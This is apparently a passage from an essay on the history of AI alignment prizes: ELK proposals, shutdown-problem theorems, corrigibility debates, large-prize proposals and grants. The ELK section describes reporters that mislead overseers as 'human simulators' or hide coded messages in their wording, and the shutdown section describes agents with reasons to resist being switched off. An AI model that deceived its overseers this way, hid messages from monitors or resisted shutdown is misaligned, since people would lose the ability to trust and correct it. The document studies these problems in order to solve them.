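Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, and then in 2020 in a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life. There, a penalty using a single randomly generated goal reduced side effects while the agent still did its task. Outsiders could check these results, unlike a taxonomy. Turner's attempts to explain why the penalty worked also led to theorems, published in 2021, about when an agent's best strategy tends to involve gaining power. Kosoy's agenda led to infra-Bayesianism, a body of mathematics for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to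 describe completely. She and Alexander Appel began publishing it in 2020.

### Would the work have existed anyway?

When the second round's winners were announced, one reader questioned giving first prize to Everitt and Hutter's paper, which was 67 pages long and had obviously been in progress before the round began. The reader saw no point in rewarding it if the prize was meant to stimulate work that would not otherwise have happened.

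Christiano replied that his long-term goal was a world in which people who do good alignment research have plenty of money. Restricting the prize to work it had caused, he argued, would "save" money only in the sense that he would have it instead of a researcher. It would also make it harder to assess whether the prize had led to the work, since every winner would have to make it look as though it had. He already wished there was less social pressure to do so.

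In Garrabrant's terms, this is a warning about adversarial Goodhart. The judges can assess an entry's quality by reading it, but their main evidence about whether the prize caused it is what the entrant tells them. One of the organizers asked the critics to suggest a rule that would have excluded the paper. The reply was that no explicit rule would be wise, for "goodheart related reasons", and that judges should use unstated discretion instead. Another reader added that a prize meant to raise the prestige of useful work has to go to the most useful work, whether or not the prize motivated the winners.

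Christiano's argument is a convincing reason not to write counterfactual effect into the rules. It is a less convincing defence of the prize itself, because someone who only wants good researchers to have money can give them grants instead. It also does not show whether the prize caused any work.

The best evidence that it did concerns "Goodhart Taxonomy". Garrabrant said that the post had been in his drafts folder for months, 20% written, and that he probably would not have finished it without the prize. He thought that finishing it also got him writing in public, and so caused the posts that followed. He was still eligible for further prizes when he said this, which is the situation Christiano worried about. But when he submitted the post, he had pointed the judges to an earlier post of his so that they could check how much was new. The earlier post had one category fewer, no names for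 the categories, fewer examples and nothing about how to avoid each failure. Later papers mostly use the names and the full set of four categories, which he added for the prize.

Kosoy said that without the prize she would probably not have written her agenda, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but thought an essay would suit this prize. The vague criteria seem to have helped, because a prize for theorems would have reinforced the reluctance that had kept her from explaining why she worked on her chosen problems. She said this after the organizers had closed the prize, so she had less reason than Garrabrant to flatter them.

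In both cases the researcher already had the ideas, and the prize prompted them to write those ideas up. The effect is modest but inexpensive, and the judges' preference for clear exposition suits a prize that works this way.

It is less clear whether the prize brought new people into the field. One reader of the first results reported putting actual effort into alignment because of the prize, but was confident that the money was not the reason. The reader guessed that the prize showed amateurs that serious researchers wanted to hear from them. One entrant said the competition had prompted him to flesh out an idea he had had for months, and another revived a blog after four years to enter, but neither won. The entries that were most clearly written because of the prize were often not the ones the judges thought best, so a sponsor who wants both quality and new work has to trade one against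 the other.

After the fourth round, a commenter wrote that none of the winners seemed to have had a full-time occupation that kept them from working on alignment. Turner objected that he had developed whitelisting in his spare time, while researching molecule design and finishing his coursework. He said he had spent five to ten hours a week on it over a few months, and that he had developed the idea for his application to an alignment research group and then extended it as a statistics project. Although he was a newcomer, the application and the project had already given him reasons besides the prize to do the work.

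Another commenter said they had stopped thinking about the prize because most of the winners were fairly well-established people who would have done their work anyway. In 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities considered a much larger contest and was still asking who would enter one but not otherwise do alignment research.

### Why it stopped

The organizers closed the prize when they announced the fourth round's winners. They said it had stimulated a lot of good work, but participation was slowing from round to round and they did not think it worth continuing in its current form. Slepnev wrote in the comments that he had suggested stopping and the others had agreed. His main reason was that it was "not fun to work on a project without growth", even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for making the prize grow.

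He thought that novelty had attracted many of the early entrants. One participant suggested a different cause, having felt discouraged in the second round because the winning entries looked more polished than a beginner could match. If this reaction was common, the quality of the winning entries put off some newcomers. The organizers changed the rules for the last round, giving people five and a half months and limiting them to one entry each, but this did not reverse the decline.

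Money does not seem to have been the main constraint, at least at this scale. The promised minimum divided by the number of entries rose from at most $125 in the first round to $1,000 in the fourth, while the number of entries fell. Slepnev doubted that anyone would do good work just for a chance at $5,000, and expected that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. He considered prestige the stronger incentive, but prestige depended on people taking part, so each small round made the next less attractive.

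Several people thought he had given up too soon. One argued that four rounds were too few to extrapolate from. This person reasoned that as entries fell, each entrant's chance of winning rose, so the number should settle above zero, and that if a round produced nothing good, the organizers could keep the money. The last two rounds differed by only two entries, which gives some support to the idea that the number was settling. But the fourth round was open for more than twice as long as the third, so the rate of entry was still falling.

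In a more ambitious reply, one commenter defended rewarding established researchers. The commenter argued that if a few people produce most of the valuable research, they will win at first, and the prize will look like a waste of money. Promising newcomers will respond only when they believe that the rewards will continue, and they may need more than a year to become good enough. The commenter thought the organizers should have committed in advance to keep paying, so that people could plan six months of work around the prize, but admitted that this would be expensive "in terms of both money and trust". This is a reasonable theory of how a prize might change a field, but the prize lasted fourteen months, which was too short to test it.

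Another commenter proposed splitting the prize in two. One prize would be for the best work and would be meant to gain prestige, like famous prizes in other fields. The other would support people without funding. Every entry above some threshold of quality would win money, less any salary or grant the winner had already received for the same work. This would answer the complaint about Everitt and Hutter, because checking a winner's salary is much easier than guessing what they would have done without the prize.

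Mowshowitz promised that within a month he would write up the lessons he had learned, and asked people to pester him if he didn't. They did, but a later reader searched his posts and could not find the account, and there is no sign that it ever appeared.

Slepnev said in the discussion that he had come to think the money would be better spent on bringing more people into the field than on a prize for the best work. He thought beginners needed gradual rewards instead of a single high-stakes contest, so he preferred something like a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Others warned that money would not produce more mentors, because the people able to mentor were already short of time. Kosoy, who had won $11,500 over three rounds, offered to mentor new researchers for about four hours a week and asked how to let them know.

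## Later alignment contests and the search for a million-dollar question

The AI Alignment Prize had an open call, so its judges could reward anything they found illuminating. In 2022, other sponsors began naming a problem in advance. Entrants then knew what to work on, but the sponsors had to decide what would count as progress on problems they did not expect anyone to solve by the deadline.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

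In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. The system then chooses a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow.

Suppose one of these plans lets a robber take the diamond and block the camera with a screen showing a film of it. The footage looks perfect, so people approve the plan. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that footage without representing the robber and the screen. The problem is to train another part of the system, the reporter, to use this hidden information when people ask whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues call this eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

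People can train the reporter only on questions that they can answer themselves, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's model of the world into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with whatever a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers match when people can tell what happened, but differ when the footage is misleading. Training could produce either reporter. If the training answers contain any mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

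The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and Xu worked, treats such problems as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce the wrong reporter. ARC wanted a method for which nobody could find a counterexample. In December 2021 it hoped that within a year it would be much closer to such a method, or would at least understand what made the problem so difficult.

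In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the builder's role to the public. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for an entry that survived every counterexample ARC had already described, even if a new one then broke it. An entry could earn up to $50,000 if ARC had not considered the idea before and found it promising enough, or if ARC needed a new idea to break it.

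This was a good way to judge answers to a problem nobody knew how to solve. ARC listed nine features of a hard case. One was that no action after the tampering would reveal anything wrong. Entrants had to handle a case with all nine features or argue that some of them were impossible. But a prize showed only that an entry had overcome ARC's current objections. Once ARC posted a new counterexample, later entries had to address it too, so an idea that won a prize in January might not have won one in February.

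### A proposal and its counterexample

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. In a hypothetical series of robberies, the screen goes up in 1 second, then ½ second, then ¼ second, and so on. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine robberies. In the tenth, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, and the whole movement falls between two frames.

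The ninth and tenth robberies are almost the same event, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers about them. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then suddenly says that the diamond is safe. Training could therefore penalize sudden changes. Let z and z′ be two internal states of the predictor, and let R be the reporter's answer to a numerical question, such as how far the diamond is from its pedestal. The reporter pays a penalty when

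|R(z) − R(z′)| is large although |z − z′| is small.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. "The diamond is in the vault" and "The diamond is not in the vault" differ by one short word, so the two internal states are close together, but they describe very different worlds. An honest reporter has to give very different answers for these similar states, and the penalty may then favour the human simulator. Making the predictor use a smoother representation might help, but nobody knows whether a suitable one always exists. Even in simple physics, a tiny change in a ball's momentum can greatly change where it is a few seconds later.

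Marks's proposal was one of six kinds that won prizes, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*:

| Proposal | Why it might produce an honest reporter | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI | Honest answers contain useful information about the predictor | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
| Require continuity | A human simulator changes its answers abruptly | The predictor's internal states may themselves be discontinuous |
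| Penalize use of many parts of the predictor | A human simulator needs the details of the footage | It may take fewer parts to work out what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state | This removes details that a human simulator needs | The compression may itself simulate a human |
| Change one fact inside the predictor and ask what follows | Honest answers should fit together sensibly | The reporter notices the change and invents a consistent story |
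| Train reporters for a series of ever better predictors | Honesty may be simplest at the start, and each update is small | A predictor may acquire an entirely new way of predicting |

ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, all below the advertised maximum of $50,000. It also gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, bringing the total paid to $274,000.

Whether a proposal won a prize or an honourable mention depended on which counterexamples ARC regarded as new. For example, many people proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI. A reporter could cheat by varying its wording, so that "yes" and "yes, it is" carried different secret messages. ARC thought that this trick was nearly always available, and proposals that it defeated received only honourable mentions. Some entrants won prizes for removing the wording from the answers and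 checking that the answers were consistent, although a reporter might still hide its code in invented answers about things that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. ARC admitted that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and that its standards had shifted slightly halfway through.

ARC also wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. More than half of its listed winners had proposed some version of the reporter that helps a second AI. This may mean that there are few fairly easy ideas. But the entrants had all been told to read the same long report, which set out ARC's way of thinking and many of its own attempts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

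The contest did draw people in. One winner, replying to *Prizes for ELK proposals* on LessWrong after about a month on the forum, confirmed that the award was an incentive to try harder at ELK. It also produced a neat example of how to share credit. A winner of an earlier ELK prize, in a comment on the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, estimated that the winning idea would have been half as likely without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what a person adds over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first, with nobody there to use it, and adds ½ if it comes second. The average is

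(0 + ½) / 2 = ¼,

so the winner suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money.

No entry solved ELK. By the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center had turned to another open problem, how to formalize the assumption that quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The no-coincidence conjecture of 2025 belongs to the same line of work and is stated much more exactly than ELK, which lacks an exact statement partly because nobody has defined what it means for a model to "know" something.

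### The AI Alignment Awards

In November 2022 the AI Alignment Awards, funded by Open Philanthropy, opened two contests for essays of about 500 words. One was on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. For example, a program trained on a game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to run to the right, and keep doing so when the coin is somewhere else. The other was on the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that does its job well and still lets people switch it off. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then no longer pursue that goal.

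The organizers offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work but expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. They mainly wanted to find people new to the field and did not expect them to solve either problem. Entrants could propose a solution, identify a new difficulty, or define the shutdown problem more rigorously.

In July 2023 the AI Alignment Awards announced seven main winners from 118 submissions. They received $5,000 to $16,000 each, $61,000 in total, and five more entrants got $1,000. The judges often praised a winner's understanding of the problem rather than the proposal itself. John Wentworth wrote that Thane Ruthenis's proposal "isn't particularly promising", but Ruthenis won $11,000 for an unusually strong grasp of one part of goal misgeneralization. This fits an early version of the rules, which gave a quarter of the marks for understanding the problem and another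 quarter for explaining the proposal's limitations.

Two of the winners on shutdown proved theorems. Elliott Thornley, who won the largest prize, showed that under certain conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Thornley chose to drop the condition that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone who is exactly indifferent between tea and coffee will take the tea if it comes with a biscuit. But people choosing between two careers often have no preference, and still have none after a small pay rise in one of them. Thornley proposed agents that lack a preference in this stronger sense between any two futures in which shutdown comes at different times, so that they would have no reason to give anything up to change the time. The judge Nate Soares called the work "a great start",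 and Thornley acknowledged that the method for training such agents was speculative.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a proof that two attractive conditions conflict. One is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the action with the higher expected value. The other is that if an action is better than another when shutdown happens, and also better when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, however the chances of shutdown differ. The second condition is meant to stop the agent from paying to influence whether it is shut down. The conflict appears with four actions, for instance these:

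| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

A is better than B whether or not shutdown happens, so the agent prefers A to B. B and C carry the same chance of shutdown, and B has the higher expected value, so the agent prefers B to C. For the same reasons, it prefers C to D and D to A. These preferences form a circle, so any sensible agent has to violate one of the conditions. Anyone can check this argument in a few minutes. Soares expected it to be useful for testing proposed solutions, because one can ask which condition each gives up.

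### Who should judge, and whether the problem was open

The contest's judging panel drew criticism as soon as the organizers announced it. One researcher counted only one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference among the four judges, and feared outsiders would conclude that the field had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't persuade a single senior machine-learning researcher to take part. Sam Bowman added that the combination of large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers, even if the judging was fair.

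The organizers replied that the judges were among the few people who had thought hard about these two problems, and that established researchers were not the main audience. They agreed that precise criteria and a more diverse panel would be better, but said the problems were not yet defined well enough for precise criteria. The first critic was not convinced, and guessed that more than 60% of the people in his lab would react badly.

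This reply is reasonable about the criteria but weaker about the panel, because vague criteria make it more important that judges don't all share the same assumptions. The rules required proposed solutions to the shutdown problem to address the challenges in a 2015 paper on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. Soares was the paper's first author, so an entrant who thought it had misstated the problem would have had to persuade him.

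Koen Holtman, who had written several papers on corrigibility, held a similar view. He considered the technical problem "mostly solved", even for AI systems as capable as people, and wanted the contest to ask how to make companies use the solutions. When readers asked for evidence, he listed papers with mathematical treatments of agents indifferent to being switched off, agents that stop and ask a supervisor when unsure, and systems that plan only a short way ahead. He thought the 2015 paper had proved that one approach failed, and that people retelling this result had turned it into a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard.

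One reader answered that an agent able to do things no human can do must search for ways to reach a goal, and that a real solution has to make this kind of search safe. On that view, a system that is easy to switch off because it barely pursues goals doesn't count as a solution. Another reader, who had begun reading one of Holtman's papers, thought it might solve the problem for an agent with a known mathematical goal in a toy world. This reader thought it would be harder to get a training process to produce an agent with the intended goal at all. Holtman replied that until somebody builds such an AI system, both optimists and pessimists are speculating about how hard it will be to make it corrigible.

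People in this exchange disagreed about whether Holtman's theorems answered the question, but nobody pointed to an error in the proofs. People disagree similarly about Hilbert's sixth problem, but they at least have a single text to interpret. An author who marked corrigibility as "solved" or "open" on a list would mostly be recording a choice of definition. Most people who fund work on it evidently consider it open. The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026), which aimed to award at least $200,000 that year, includes clarifying the concept among the work it seeks.

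### ALTER's prize for a theorem or a definition

ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, offered $50,000 in September 2022 for the best substantial contribution to Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy, who ran the contest, gave entrants more than a year and listed eight topics, such as how an agent can learn when some of its mistakes are irreversible. To be substantial, an entry had to contain either a relevant new theorem that was hard to prove, or a new and unexpected definition with "an array of natural properties". She also named earlier results that would have qualified when they were new.

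These criteria are about as exact as criteria for a definition can be, because a sponsor can't describe the right definition in advance but can say what a good one should do and give examples. Under the rules, judges would score each finalist from 0 to 4, for a maximum total of 16, and ALTER would keep the money if nobody reached 12.

The contest received only one submission, which did not win the prize. The result is weak evidence of how hard the eight topics are, because hardly anyone tried them. Competing meant learning unusual and difficult mathematics, with no promise of guidance, for a chance at a prize smaller than many researchers' annual income. ALTER also excluded anyone it employed or supported, which was fair but ruled out some of the people who knew the subject best. One reader was excited by the announcement but regretted being "far from good enough" to contribute.

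ELK attracted 197 proposals partly because an entrant could read one report and suggest an idea in a few pages. The number of entries in the three contests therefore reflects how much work it took to enter more than it reflects progress on the problems. ALTER mainly wanted to find somebody to hire, and its contest drew a single weak entry, which was disappointing but cost little.

### A billion dollars for the right question

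By 2022 some people thought that alignment needed much larger prizes. A LessWrong user asked which problems would suit prizes of $1 million to $10 million, modeled on the Millennium Prize Problems. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, had asked what result would justify a prize of $1 billion. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, listed alignment prizes among the projects it wanted to fund, but the exchange collapsed that November.

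Rethink Priorities studied the idea that autumn. The author spent about 16 hours on it, called the results very preliminary, and gave a 70% chance that the cost would be between $10 million and $2 billion. To estimate the benefit, the study started from someone else's guess that people had spent a million hours on P versus NP, and multiplied it by seven for all the Millennium problems. Spread over about 20 years, that is 350,000 hours a year. The study's middle scenario was that an alignment prize would attract half a year's worth, or 175,000 hours, at a cost of

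$1,000,000,000 / 175,000 ≈ $5,700 per hour.

A $100 million prize that attracted as much work would cost a tenth of that. The author gave a 5% chance to an optimistic scenario in which the prize would attract 1.75 million hours of work. The study's estimate for all AI safety work up to then was 3.1 million hours.

These figures are weak evidence. There is no good reason to think that the other six problems each received as much attention as P versus NP. More importantly, the calculation counts every hour as a result of the prize, although mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 and Perelman was studying Ricci flow before the Millennium Prizes existed. The true number of extra hours could be close to zero. The calculation also errs in the other direction by treating the billion dollars as spent, when the sponsor pays only if somebody wins. The author later conceded that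 the Millennium Prizes were a poor baseline and that existing alignment or machine-learning contests would have provided better figures.

The study is more useful on what a sponsor would need. The author's main obstacle was that nobody had a "Billion Dollar Question". A suitable question would need near-consensus support from alignment researchers, appeal to the outsiders it was meant to attract, and scrutiny from somebody sceptical of such prizes. Entrants would also need to know what a winning answer looked like, because few people would spend years on a problem if winning depended on whether five alignment researchers liked the result. The study cites an estimate that at most five people were seriously comparing research agendas to see which questions mattered most.

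### Why nobody could write it

The questions that people could state exactly were not worth a billion dollars. A proof of the natural latents conjecture, or a space of agents for Garrabrant's problem, would interest a few researchers but leave most of the alignment problem unsolved. A method for building a highly capable AI system that reliably does what people intend would be worth the money, but there is no agreed test for one. A sponsor could wait to see whether the system behaved well, but by then it might be too late for the prize to matter.

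Rethink Priorities leaned towards engineering problems, where an entry either works or doesn't. The FTX Future Fund's examples included fully explaining the workings of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system from 2014. Such goals are easier to judge, but entrants can reach a target in ways the sponsor didn't want. Another suggestion was a prize for high scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods. TruthfulQA includes many questions chosen because an earlier model, GPT-3, got them wrong. A model that was no more truthful could therefore score better by making different mistakes.

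ELK shows why a better test may not be enough. Suppose a sponsor offers a billion dollars for a system that answers honestly, and checks thousands of its answers. The human simulator would pass as easily as the direct translator, because their answers differ only where the judges can't tell what is true. To distinguish them, the judges would have to look inside the system and know what to look for, which is most of the problem the prize was supposed to solve.

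Some supporters of a large prize replied that offering one for solving all of alignment would do no harm, since nobody would collect it without a real solution. But somebody would have to examine every claimed solution, and might approve a wrong one. Another proposal was to turn ARC's game into a tournament, in which judges would rank builders against each other and breakers against each other. This would make judging easier, but the tournament, like the Loebner Prize for the "most human" computer, would have a winner even in a year without progress.

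One person answered the LessWrong question by suggesting that the million dollars should go to whoever clearly defined the alignment problem. The suggestion has merit. Turing's definition of a computing machine mattered more than most theorems, and it made a negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem possible. But a sponsor who can't say what would solve alignment probably can't say which definition of alignment is right either. Much of the evidence for Turing's definition accumulated over the following decades, so a judge who had to decide by the end of 1936 would have had much less of it.

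A sponsor could still pay for definitions in stages. It could give small awards to those that survive the known counterexamples, as ARC did with training methods, and keep most of the money for a definition that other researchers are still using ten years later. That larger award would be a recognition prize and would do little to support researchers in the meantime.

Exact questions have also become a less attractive way to recruit people. Rethink Priorities hoped that a large prize would interest brilliant mathematicians in alignment. By autumn 2026, a company's AI agents could settle a famous problem within days, so such a prize might go to a company whose researchers learned little about alignment in the process.

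### Bounties and prizes since 2024

The natural latents conjecture, for which Wentworth and Lorell had offered $500, is a small example of this change. According to an edit to their 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, one step in their proof was invalid and they could not repair it. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw, then tried and failed to prove the conjecture themselves. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* suggested that an automated theorem prover might find a proof within a year or two.

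It took less than a year. Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, presented a proof in Lean after about a month of work with language models. The theorem says that there is a constant C such that, for any two finite observables X₁ and X₂, some deterministic latent Γ satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × (I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂))

for every stochastic latent Λ. Here H(Γ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Γ that remains once one knows X₁. If the errors on the right are small, those on the left are at most C times as large.

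Lorell's proof gave C = 1771, which is too large to be useful in practice unless the original errors are tiny. The failed proof would have given 9, and numerical tests suggest the true value is about 2. Within weeks, readers using AI models had lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96. Before the proof appeared, one reader had written the conjecture in Lean without using AI. That reader later found that Lorell's files also proved this version, which is good evidence that the computer checked the intended statement.

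Lorell had not studied the proof's details closely and did not write it out in prose. He joked that it was unfit for "even impolite human company", and hoped that a simpler proof would explain why the problem had been so hard. Another contributor, who later used GPT-5.6 to extend the result to any number of observables, did not think the problem was particularly important for the wider research agenda. So the conjecture is settled, but its proof has so far added little to the understanding of how minds come to share concepts.

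Other recent sponsors have avoided fixed theoretical questions. Palisade Research's *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) asked for clear, reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended goals, and rewarded nine of 295 submissions. Such cases are much easier to judge than proposals for ELK because other people can rerun them, but a collection of failures doesn't show how to prevent them.

*AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) argues for paying after the fact for whatever work made the most progress, because it is hard to predict who will have a breakthrough. The Corrigibility Research Fund does this with about half of its money. It planned to award $40,000 at the end of September 2026 and at least $60,000 in mid-December for excellent work from that year, with no application required. The rest goes to grants, and the fund's manager hopes that researchers will start with a grant and win a prize later.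 Combining grants with prizes is a sensible way to meet researchers' need for an income, but one person decides which work was excellent, subject to final approval by Lightcone Infrastructure, which houses the fund.

### Grants from the Alignment Project

The largest sum went to grants. By February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had raised its Alignment Project's budget from about £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The new total is well over a hundred times what ARC paid for all the winning ELK proposals.

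The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose 60 projects for grants from more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed the applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, how usable the results would be, and the ability of the team. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board.

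None of this requires anyone to know what a solution would look like. The project published a long list of problems, which serves mainly to show economists or complexity theorists where they might contribute. But the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* invites proposals on anything that helps with two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. One grant went to a team including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are studying, among other things, how an AI system's behaviour changes when its designers choose what it remembers and forgets. It would have been very difficult to write a prize question in 2025 that called for this research.

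Grants make it harder for unknown people to take part. Contest judges can assess an anonymous essay, but the institute had to judge whether a team could do what it promised. The three projects it chose to describe all have well-known leaders. The ELK contest paid someone who had been on LessWrong for a month. Such a person could apply to the Alignment Project, but would probably need a longer record to win even the smallest grant, £50,000.

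The project's figures also measure effort rather than results. Sixty grants show that many people are now willing to work on alignment if paid, which was much less clear when ALTER received its single entry. They don't show whether any listed problem is closer to a solution, and the institute would need a separate way to judge that when the projects end. It had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.
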